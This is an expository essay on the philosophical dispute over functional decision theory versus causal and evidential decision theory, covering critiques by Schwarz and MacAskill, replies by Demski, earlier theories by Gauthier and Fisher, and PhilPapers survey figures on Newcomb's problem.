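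Another difficulty is how much else to change when an agent supposes that FDT recommends a different act in one problem. FDT's recommendations in other problems could stay the same or change too. Schwarz warns that if they change, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with these questions by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her function's output. They say that constructing such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. A recent defence, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, grants that the theory may be underdefined and sketches a version designed to avoid the problems Schwarz and MacAskill raised.

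### Joyce's theorem

The uncertainty about impossible suppositions also affects a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make about Joyce's book. A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences are coherent in certain ways, one can describe her as maximising expected utility. For example, she typically must not prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Such theorems matter because they support a decision theory without relying on intuitions about strange cases.

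Joyce proved a very general theorem of this kind about preferences and beliefs under a supposition. EDT and CDT both satisfy its conditions, but they use different kinds of supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Joyce's remark that the two theories agree about how to value prospects and differ only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate an act. They say this applies "just as readily" to FDT, which only adds logical constraints to the causal ones.

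Schwarz doubts this, because he thinks FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. One is that an agent's probabilities must still obey the rules of probability after she supposes something. His argument can be put in steps:

1. The agent is certain of basic arithmetic, and remains certain of it whatever she supposes.
2. Arithmetic entails that her decision function outputs "take one box".
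3. Whatever follows logically from something certain must be certain too, so this output has a probability of 1.
4. She is supposing that the output is "take both", so that also has a probability of 1.

Two incompatible outputs can't both have a probability of 1. She could avoid this contradiction by giving up her certainty about arithmetic, but Schwarz says that if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, there is no telling what follows.

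Yudkowsky and Soares could reject the first step. They say that an FDT agent's model will have a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability, "hopefully", on 7336, so the agent isn't completely certain of arithmetic. If her model includes only her function's output, the prediction, the boxes and the money, nothing in it contradicts the supposition, and the probabilities still add up to 1. But this works only because the model leaves out the mathematics that determines the output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

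The other condition is that an act must be true on the supposition of that act. It fails in the blackmail case, where the agent doesn't refuse in the scenario FDT uses to evaluate refusing. Switching to policies might help here too, but it would require a theorem about preferences between policies, which Yudkowsky and Soares neither state nor prove. Schwarz is right that they can't simply use Joyce's theorem, though he hasn't shown that no similar theorem is possible.

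### Counterfactuals without causation

The philosopher Brian Hedden has since proposed taking causation out of the definition. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), he argues that you should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would probably obtain if you performed it. Philosophers have usually treated this as one formulation of CDT. Hedden thinks it is a different and better theory, because what would happen if you performed an act sometimes differs from what the act would cause.

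In one of Hedden's examples, which Gallow retells, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the result you want, but you would get that result anyway, so you shouldn't throw. Hedden acknowledges that every existing version of CDT gives this answer. He thinks the answer conflicts with the idea behind those versions, which is to choose acts that are likely to cause good results.

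Another example is an act that you value for itself. You would enjoy a walk before dinner, and you also hope for cake, but the walk won't affect whether you get it. Hedden argues that CDT ignores the value of the walk, because the walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow answers that causal theorists assign values to whole outcomes, which include the act. If the walk and the cake are worth 2 each and you have an even chance of cake, walking is worth 3 and staying home is worth 1. The third kind of case involves determinism and resembles Ahmed's bet on the past.

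Gallow replies that Hedden's theory is the most popular version of CDT under another name. He argues that the founders of CDT all accepted counterfactual formulations. They used "causal" to mean that you should consider only what your choice can influence, and they kept the word partly so that people with different accounts of influence could share a theory. Much of the dispute is about labels. Hedden says his only objection to Joyce is the "terminological" one that Joyce should not call himself a causal decision theorist.

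Hedden's theory, like FDT, is defined without mentioning causation, but someone who followed it would presumably take both boxes. She would suppose an act, and Gallow takes Hedden to be using the standard counterfactuals, on which the predictor would still have forecast two boxes if the player had taken one. To reach FDT, one must therefore not only remove causation from the definition but also change which counterfactuals count and, for cases like blackmail, what the agent supposes.

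Whether MIRI's writers attack CDT as a whole depends on how broadly one uses the name. If CDT covers every theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if one did them, they attack only one reading of it and should have said so. In this broad sense, someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem because she thinks she would then find a million in it could also be a causal decision theorist.

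If "causal decision theory" means the view that only causal dependence matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, then its AI-safety critics are attacking the theory itself. Levinstein and Soares define it similarly but add that causation is "restricted to the physical dynamics of the universe". This makes their definition narrower than Lewis's, which leaves room for disagreement about what causal dependence is. A causal theorist who believed that her choice influenced her twin's could use Lewis's formula and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin.

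The narrower use of "causal decision theory" fits the debate better. Schwarz himself relies on it elsewhere in the same post, where he says that a CDT agent he designed would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

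## Do the papers report earlier philosophy and philosophers' opinions accurately?

Schwarz also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat CDT and EDT as theories that everyone agrees are faulty, and that they omit two earlier theories very like their own. The first complaint is too strong as a description of the public version of their paper, though it is true of a sentence in another paper about FDT. The second is mostly right.

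### Does everyone agree that both theories fail?

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper by saying there is "substantial disagreement" about whether CDT or EDT is better. They report the standard defence of two-boxing, and they say the most common view about the transparent-box problem is that one should take both boxes. These passages don't suggest that philosophers have given up on both theories.

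But they also say that each theory earns less than the other in some well-known cases, and that this calls both into question. They cite Gibbard and Harper, who defend CDT, for the cases that favour CDT, and Ahmed, who defends EDT, for the cases that favour EDT. Schwarz knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. Both theories have plenty of critics, but many critics of one defend the other, so it doesn't follow that many people think both are faulty.

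Schwarz also finds a mistake about EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if an agent is certain she will do something, then according to EDT she should do it. This claim comes from how they handle a division by zero. EDT uses the probability of an outcome given an act, which textbooks usually define as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that she won't take one box, the divisor is zero and the ratio has no value. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that she then doesn't consider taking one box, which leaves only one option. Schwarz replies that many people, from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov to the philosopher Alan Hájek, have denied that the probability must be undefined here. Even if it were, he sees no reason to favor the other option. Yudkowsky and Soares state their rule next to the formula, but followers of EDT don't have to accept it.

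Levinstein and Soares went further in their draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In the introduction, they say accurately that neither theory has become the consensus choice, then promise problems that they believe "should be uncontroversially fatal to both theories". This is a claim about how philosophers ought to react, and they present it as their own belief. In the abstract, they omit that qualification and write that both theories "face fatal counterexamples". Schwarz's complaint would be a fair criticism of that sentence.

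The published abstract is milder than the draft about FDT's two rivals. It says only that both "face counterexamples", which a causal theorist can accept if "counterexample" covers any case that someone has offered against a theory. But it no longer mentions the biggest gap in FDT. The draft abstract ended by admitting that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

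### What philosophers told the surveys

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers' opinions in 2009 and again in 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Both surveys asked about Newcomb's problem. In 2020, 1,785 people completed the survey, fewer than a quarter of those invited. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives figures for the 1,071 who answered this question, since the other 714 skipped it or said they didn't know the problem well enough. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives separate figures for specialists in decision theory. With the 2009 figures added, the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer are:

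| Group | Answers | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Decision theorists, 2020, departments comparable to 2009 | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% |

The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. Two-boxing seems to have become more popular among specialists since 2009, but in a group of 22 the difference is two or three people.

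The post's author thinks decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem, but still gives their answers fairly. (One slip in the post puts the gap between 21% and 73% at 58 points instead of 52.)

Levinstein and Soares set Newcomb's problem aside because intuitions about it are "strongly divided". That is accurate for philosophers in general, but less so for specialists, who favor taking both boxes by more than three to one.

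Earlier texts from MIRI's circle made the opposite mistake by exaggerating CDT's support. Yudkowsky overstated it in 2008 when he called CDT the "dominant consensus", since 61% of specialists held the view a year later. Soares exaggerated much more in 2014 when he claimed that philosophers all assume CDT.

The surveys measure how philosophers answer Newcomb's problem, not whether they support CDT. Someone who takes both boxes may still think that Egan's psychopath button refutes CDT, and someone who takes one box may follow EDT, FDT or Spohn's unusual form of CDT. So the figures show that there is no consensus among philosophers that CDT gets Newcomb's problem wrong, but they don't show how many think it gets at least one problem wrong.

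### Gauthier and Fisher

Both theories that Schwarz says the paper should have discussed judge an act by the disposition behind it. The better known comes from the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves her interests in each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and protects herself against everyone else.

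Suppose that pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and her victim gets nothing. Half the population is of each kind. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 10% of the time. The average scores are then:

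Constrained: ½ × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) + ½ × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.4

Straightforward: ½ × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) + ½ × 1 = 1.1

If straightforward maximisers could fool their victims half the time, they would average 1.5 and constrained maximisers only 1.2. So Gauthier's argument works only if people are fairly good at reading each other. He thinks they are good enough, and that a rational person would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser. He then argues that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act itself makes you worse off. Causal theorists reject this step. Yudkowsky and Soares reason in much the same way when they argue that an act is rational because it is valuable to precommit to it.

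Justin Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's theory in "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", a paper he circulated online. Roughly, he proposes that you should do what you would do if you had the best disposition to have. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition is to take one box, because the predictor fills box B for people who have it. So you should take one box. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay the driver, and the victim of a blackmailer who can predict refusals should refuse.

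Gauthier's theory is obviously similar to FDT, but there are differences. His constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, whereas a selfish FDT agent would cheat someone whose cooperation didn't depend on her own decision procedure. An FDT agent also considers more than her own dispositions. In Schwarz's case about having children, her father would have done the same thing even if she had been a different sort of person. But when she considers choosing differently, she supposes that the function she shares with her father gave a different output, and so that he chose differently too.

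A comparison with Fisher would also have helped readers judge whether FDT needs its counterpossibles. Fisher's theory gives many of the same verdicts, but the agent only has to suppose that she has a certain disposition, which doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

According to Schwarz, the manuscript he refereed mentioned neither proposal. The public version, which may differ from the manuscript here, cites Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", but its reference list includes neither *Morals by Agreement* nor Fisher's paper. It names Gauthier as one of six authors who explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", along with Spohn, Meacham, Yudkowsky himself, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* is the paper's source for the transparent-box problem.

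The article is an imperfect substitute for the book. In the article, Gauthier argues that you should keep a promise if you will still be better off than if you had never made it. The hitchhiker should therefore pay, since she loses $1,000 but would have died without the promise. He adds that you needn't carry out a threat that has failed to deter anyone, because doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never made the threat. Someone who resolves to refuse blackmail but is blackmailed anyway is in a similar position, so Gauthier's later test seems to favour paying, where FDT would often refuse.

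Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "entirely new", so it matters that they say so little about the theories most similar to it. Levinstein and Soares cite the same article by Gauthier, and argue in their draft that FDT is new because its verdicts differ from those of both CDT and EDT. But the verdicts of Gauthier's and Fisher's theories also differ from both. The idea of setting a function's output wherever anyone runs or predicts the function does seem new, and a paragraph on Fisher would have made that contribution easier to see.

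### One rejection and one acceptance

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, while the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious in the field, published Levinstein and Soares's. Neither decision establishes whether the paper is accurate.

The rejection on its own is very weak evidence. Schwarz says that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Suppose that half of all submissions describe rival theories accurately, and that a journal accepts 7.5% of these and 2.5% of the others. Then 75% of the papers it accepts are accurate, but a rejection only lowers the probability that a paper is accurate from 50% to about 49%.

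Schwarz's reasons are much better evidence than the rejection, because readers can check his examples. He says the journal rejected the paper mainly because its presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", not because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He is, however, one referee explaining a decision that the editors made. When checked, the charge about impossible situations is better supported than the charge about consensus.

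By the same arithmetic, an acceptance is stronger evidence. It shows that the journal's referees and editors thought the argument deserved other philosophers' attention. It doesn't show that CDT is wrong, since leading journals also publish defences of CDT. It also isn't an endorsement of the other paper, which has a different lead author. Levinstein and Soares introduce CDT through Lewis's and Joyce's dependency hypotheses, and a referee who approved of that was not judging the other paper's section on "Impossible Interventions".

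Their draft does contain a milder version of the description of CDT that Schwarz objects to. They write that CDT agents consider what would happen if their "limbs were to move differently", whereas FDT agents consider what would happen if their algorithm reached a different verdict. Schwarz would presumably reply, as he did to Yudkowsky and Soares, that a CDT agent can also imagine deciding differently.

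### How many academics accept FDT?

Critics of FDT also make claims about what philosophers think. In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog wrote that the number of academic decision theorists who accept it is "literally zero". He had originally counted one, Levinstein, but added a correction saying that Levinstein doesn't accept FDT.

He doesn't quote Levinstein or say how he found out, so this is a second-hand report. It is plausible, because philosophers sometimes develop a theory they find interesting without being convinced of it. But the original mistake shows that inferring people's beliefs from the papers they sign is risky, and the corrected figure of zero isn't based on a survey. Neither PhilPapers survey asked about FDT. Even if all 48 specialists in the 2020 survey had been asked about FDT and had rejected it, the true share of supporters among decision theorists could still be as high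 as about 6%.

Later in the post, he says that about 100% of the relevant experts reject views like FDT even after considering them at length, but many of the specialists in the survey may never have studied FDT. He also suggests that philosophers have responded to it mostly by writing papers that explain what is wrong with it, but the two critiques he recommends, by Schwarz and MacAskill, are both blog posts. Schwarz doesn't cite a survey when he says that most causal theorists would deny that CDT gets the disputed cases wrong. His claim is safer, though, because people don't usually defend a theory they think gives wrong answers.

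Bentham's Bulldog grants that philosophers have proposed ideas similar to FDT but names none of them, so his post has the same gap that Schwarz found in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One recent example is Preston Greene's essay in the collection *Newcomb's Problem*. According to the collection's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Greene explores a "success-first" approach, which looks for the decision theories that would, under idealised conditions, be most effective at bringing about what is ultimately valuable. When Greene applies this test to dispositions to choose, it favours a theory that recommends taking only one box, even when both boxes are transparent.

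## Which words did the two sides use in different senses?

Greene's test ranks dispositions by how much good they bring about. A causal theorist can accept the ranking and still take both boxes, because she thinks the best disposition to have can lead someone to choose the wrong act. Similar misunderstandings occur throughout the dispute. One side applies a word to single acts while the other applies it to ways of choosing them, so each finds the other's claims obviously false.

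### "Rational"

Most causal theorists call a choice rational if it makes the most sense given what the chooser believes and wants at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word for decision procedures that our best theory of how to act endorses. They say this in reply to Burgess and Joyce, who think it can be rational to follow CDT in a Newcomb's problem today and arrange not to follow it in one tomorrow. But Burgess and Joyce were judging acts, so using the word for procedures can't show that they were wrong, and their critics' paper offers no other reply at that point.

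In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows two terms from moral philosophy to separate these senses. A criterion of rightness is the standard an act must meet to be right, and a decision procedure is a set of rules people follow to meet that standard. For example, utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but they may produce more of it by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie.

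MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares most often argue that FDT is the best procedure to run, and then judge acts by whether they fit that procedure. If so, he says, CDT and EDT are the wrong theories to compare it with. Nobody can calculate expected utilities constantly, so the best procedure for a person to run would consist mostly of rough rules. It would also depend on the person's surroundings. In a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake, she would be better off with any other theory.

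MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, applies the causal standard to anything we can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can imply that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example if other people can tell what sort of person you are. The cooperator then acts wrongly because of a disposition she was right to have. He thinks this gives us everything we want from FDT without its problems.

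Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied under MacAskill's post that FDT's defenders deliberately mix the levels. In their view, the best procedure follows the best policy, and the best policy takes the best acts. Distinguishing the levels clarifies this claim but doesn't refute it. So MacAskill is only partly right that FDT addresses a different question from CDT. FDT's defenders do judge acts, and they think that someone looking at a full box B should leave the $1,000. Global CDT allows that the best procedure can produce a wrong act, and they deny this. Global CDT also doesn't give all of FDT's advice about dispositions. Once a predictor has examined you and made her prediction, becoming a one-boxer can't change it, so under global CDT her prediction gives you no reason to become one.

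### "Outperforms"

Yudkowsky and Soares often say that FDT outperforms its rivals or that its followers achieve more utility. MacAskill went through the paper and found several versions of the claim, which call for different comparisons:

| Wording in the paper | What one would have to compare |
|---|---|
| FDT agents "get more of what they want out of life" | totals over a lifetime |
| "on average, if they face the dilemma repeatedly" | averages over many rounds of one problem |
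| more utility "in expectation" | expected values, from some unstated point in time |
| what theories "tend to achieve in practice" | results in the actual world |
| superior in "fair problems" | results in a loosely defined class of problems |
| best even if it means "imagining worlds in which her observations were different" | results in situations the agent isn't in |

Different comparisons can have different winners. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the takings are:

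| | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that box B is full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sees that box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over all games | $11,000 | $990,010 |

The follower of CDT does at least as well whatever she sees, but far worse on average. Schwarz compares agents who face the same choice, so he says there is an obvious sense in which CDT agents fare better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare average outcomes. (Schwarz describes the predictor slightly differently, and in his version CDT agents also do better when box B is empty.)

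Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example of 2010 has the same pattern. People with the gene do better if they chew, and so do people without it, yet chewers as a group die more often. Yudkowsky looked at the two groups separately, since chewing gum doesn't affect whether you have the gene. In the transparent-box problem, he and Soares use the overall average, because they think that what you see depends on the output of your decision procedure. So we can't tell from the figures which theory performs better until we decide what depends on the agent's choice, and the theories differ on that.

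Schwarz grants that the averages would interest an engineer who wanted to build an agent that did well over its lifetime. But he says the result would still depend on the agent's environment, because someone might offer FDT's followers only bad and worse options. A commenter answered that no decision theory can protect an agent from people who punish it for having that theory. Schwarz replied that average success in a population isn't an adequate test anyway. He prefers to compare results across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do better by that test. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

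The argument about a beloved daughter caused further confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that she followed FDT. MacAskill replies that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. A commenter objected that once she is born, her decision theory makes no difference to whether she has the gene. MacAskill and the commenter can both be right, because on the textbook reading of the smoking lesion, hearing that she doesn't smoke would be good news about her health, though persuading her not to smoke wouldn't improve it. EDT judges choices by what one would be glad to hear. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that standard in the smoking lesion, so it is odd for them to appeal to it here.

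### "Fair" and "dominated"

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their strongest claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because players can choose what they do.

Schwarz points out that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT in fair problems. If it means the kind of dependence that causal theorists recognise, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the player has no control over what is in box B. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

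Demski agrees that the paper should have described a setting in which "fair" has a precise meaning. He suggests single-player games drawn as a tree of moves and chance events. Such a tree cannot represent someone who punishes players for using a particular decision theory, and one can calculate the average payoff of every complete strategy. But to include a predictor, the tree has to let the player's strategy determine the prediction as well as the act. A causal theorist will accept this if the player chooses a strategy before the predictor examines her, but not if she is already standing in front of the boxes.

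*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, complains that people who object to the idea of fair problems would never scrutinize any other way of making decisions so closely. That may be true, but fairness can't be the basis for choosing between two theories whose followers disagree about which problems are fair.

The two sides also use "dominated" differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one act dominates another if, holding the rest of the world constant, switching to it is sometimes better and never worse. For causal theorists, the rest of the world includes the prediction, which makes taking one box the standard example of a dominated act. FDT lets the prediction vary with the choice. Their claim that FDT agents "steer clear of dominated actions" may therefore be true in FDT's sense, but a causal theorist will take it for a blunder.

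Levinstein and Soares are more careful in Death on Olympus, where they call climbing the mountain "causally dominated". If you held Death's accuracy fixed rather than his location, the only possibility would be that he is waiting wherever you go. Climbing would then dominate, because it would yield $500 and not climbing would yield nothing.

### "Decision problem"

In Bomb, you can pay $100 to take the empty right-hand box, or you can take the left-hand one and burn to death. MacAskill designed the case to exclude the usual reasons for stubbornly refusing to pay. The predictor, who made her forecast by running a simulation of you, is long dead. You have a happy life, but you are the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict your choices again, so you have no reputation to protect and no future blackmailer to deter.

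MacAskill says that FDT's advice to go left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that someone who is certain what each of her options will bring should take the best one. He thinks this should be among the most basic constraints on a decision theory.

Demski answers that FDT's followers have a different notion of a decision problem. They evaluate a policy by the prior, the probabilities that held before anyone made a prediction or saw a bomb. Someone whose policy is to go left even when she sees a bomb will see one only if the predictor errs, so her risk of burning is 1 in 10²⁴. Someone whose policy is to go right will almost certainly pay $100. Under the prior, going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

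He concludes that one shouldn't state a decision problem without specifying how agents predictably get into it. Under CDT and EDT, the history stops mattering once you can see the bomb, and "burn or pay $100" is the same problem with or without a predictor. Under FDT, the predictor makes it a very different problem. Demski and MacAskill therefore agree about what FDT recommends and roughly why. But a person looking at the bomb still has to choose, however unlikely she was to end up there, and she may not find the earlier odds helpful.

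Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, gave an example with smaller stakes in which following Guaranteed Payoffs leaves you worse off. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 or lose $1. She pays when you win only if she predicts that you would pay when you lose. Once you have lost, paying costs $1 and gets you nothing, so under the principle you should keep the dollar. Someone who follows the principle never wins anything, while someone who pays after losing gains 50 cents a game on average. Other commenters pointed out that the principle also rules out paying the driver in the hitchhiker case. So FDT's defenders know that they are rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs.

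MacAskill misunderstood one of Demski's points. In a comment on a draft, Demski had told him that FDT should do well in expected utility "with respect to the prior". MacAskill objected that this standard would have you choose an avocado sandwich if you once expected to prefer avocado, even after you found that you prefer hummus. It wouldn't, because a policy can take account of what you learn. "Choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value from the start than "choose avocado". MacAskill's mistake is partly excusable, since he found no mention of this standard in the paper. Demski was drawing on updateless decision theory (UDT), which *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* groups with FDT as a successor to Yudkowsky's 2010 theory.

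Schwarz's readers also disagreed with him about how agents get into his blackmail case. One said his example was logically impossible, since a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz explained that he meant a very reliable blackmailer, not a perfect one. James, a commenter, replied that FDT would then pay if the demand was small enough. Schwarz agreed that whether FDT pays depends on the error rate, but said his objection needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough.

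### "You"

MacAskill says that the FDT agent takes the left-hand box "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) denies that she knows this. The simulated agent sees the same things as the real one, so she can't tell which one she is. If she is the simulation, taking the left-hand box burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave out the bomb.

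The post compares her to someone who wakes up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in front of her holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. She can't tell how the coin landed, so it doesn't help to ask what she should do if it landed tails.

This defence depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill doesn't specify. A commenter under his critique worked through both possibilities. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would have gone left. Someone who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and even UDT tells her to go right. If the simulation did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. But if she cares only about herself, she should still go right, because going left will kill her if she is real and her choice makes no difference to her if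 she is simulated. Going left makes sense only if she also cares about what happens to her copy.

Readers of the 2025 post also pointed out that the predictor could have studied your brain without simulating you. In that case you couldn't be a simulation, yet FDT would apparently still recommend going left. So the chance that you are a simulation can't be the general justification for FDT's advice.

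*Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) argues more broadly that if your algorithm runs in several places, no further fact settles which of them is really you. A LessWrong user called dxu had used a similar idea against Schwarz, arguing that the person facing blackmail could be either the real you or a hypothetical one, depending on whether you pay. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He uses "you" for the person who is now deciding, while his critics use it for a decision procedure, wherever it runs or is modeled. "You can avoid being blackmailed by refusing" is false of a person who has already received the threat, though it may be true of the procedure.

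### "Running the same algorithm"

MacAskill reads FDT as taking a prediction into account only if the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, or something like a representation of it. Most predictors wouldn't need to do this. One might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Another might have watched your past choices, or painted the transparent box your favourite colour so that you would struggle to leave it. MacAskill says that FDT would treat all these correlations as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate FDT.

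Yudkowsky and Soares gave MacAskill some grounds for this reading. They define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function, and they assume that Newcomb's predictor builds a representation of the player, which might be a simulation, a mental model or notes on paper. But his reading is too narrow for a passage in Levinstein and Soares's draft, which uses a broader notion. They say Death might just look you up in an appointment book, without knowing anything about how you think. If the book is reliable, its entry for you still depends on your decision procedure.

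Elsewhere in the same draft, however, Levinstein and Soares accept a verdict much like the one he complains about. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on her decision. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about the appointment book. The eye-colour predictor is right about 99% of blue-eyed people, so reliability alone can't make a prediction depend on your choice. Presumably the book would have had a different entry if you had been going to choose differently, whereas your eyes would have been the same colour. But applying this test to less obvious cases requires an account of counterpossibles, which FDT lacks. MacAskill makes the same point when he calls FDT a "promissory note".

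MacAskill's nationality example has a weakness. If an Englishwoman knows the predictor considers only nationality, then her taking one box isn't evidence that box B is full. As one commenter noticed, EDT might then also recommend taking both boxes. To create a conflict between EDT and CDT, MacAskill needs a player who is unsure of her nationality or of the predictor's method. Demski thinks FDT should take both boxes against some weak predictors, but he sympathizes with the broader worry that it takes both boxes more often than we would like.

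MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there, but differ only in notation if it means "positive". A commenter replied that a translation between them is enough, just as it wouldn't matter if your simulation answered in French.

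That may resolve the calculator example, but MacAskill raises a harder problem for FDT. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match your decision procedure, FDT would require you to suppose that it changed whenever you considered a different choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

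### What is decision theory for?

Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, introduce an interview with Christiano, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI. They released the part on decision theory as a separate outtake because they thought it had gone badly. *Christiano decision theory excerpt* transcribes his answer when asked why philosophers had taken so little interest in theories like MIRI's.

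Christiano separates two disputes. The first is between causal and evidential reasoning, and he thinks both communities are divided on it. The second is about updatelessness, which means sticking to the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you were in. He thinks this second dispute is largely semantic, because the two communities have different ideas of what decision theory is for and use words like "right" differently. If the aim is to program an AI, he expects everyone to favour something closer to an updateless theory. He says even causal theorists wouldn't recommend an AI that used CDT, because building one would have bad consequences.

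He overestimates how far the two sides agree. Schwarz had already said he would build an agent that follows CDT and has unselfish desires. MacAskill thinks the best program for an AI would be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as an account of how anyone should choose, not only as a proposal for engineering.

In July 2026, a contributor to LessWrong proposed calling the community's project "commitment theory" instead of decision theory. A person would make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made it pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and even takes the left-hand box in Bomb. She acts out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that the act is irrational. This leaves philosophers free to use "rational" for single acts. But a causal theorist would make the commitment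 only for the sake of predictions that the commitment could still influence. The contributor answers that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for earlier predictions to matter. That is plausible for humans, but less so for an AI system if someone has kept a copy of its original code, as in Retro Blackmail.

### What clearer words don't settle

Schwarz tidied up a reader's example that can be stated without the disputed words. On Monday, Alice gave Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9, and she can do nothing to him if he refuses. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would tell him to do on Friday. FDT would tell him to return the $9, and this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10.

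Fred keeps his $20 if he follows CDT, but if he follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10 and hands over the $9. Both sides can agree on everything that happened and on what he would do under each theory, but they still disagree about whether the $20 already in his wallet should settle the matter.

The twin prisoner's dilemma raises a separate disagreement. Neither player has learned anything that could make a policy look worse now than it did at the start, so it doesn't matter whether they judge it from the prior or from the present. Each player still has to decide whether the twin's choice depends on their own. Schwarz took back the word "insane" for FDT's advice to cooperate in this case when he answered a critic on LessWrong, though he still thinks the advice is wrong.

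FDT's defenders also need to explain when two processes run the same function, and what would follow if that function had a different output. MacAskill thinks they might be able to do this with a great deal of work, but he doubts it would be worthwhile, because any version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs.
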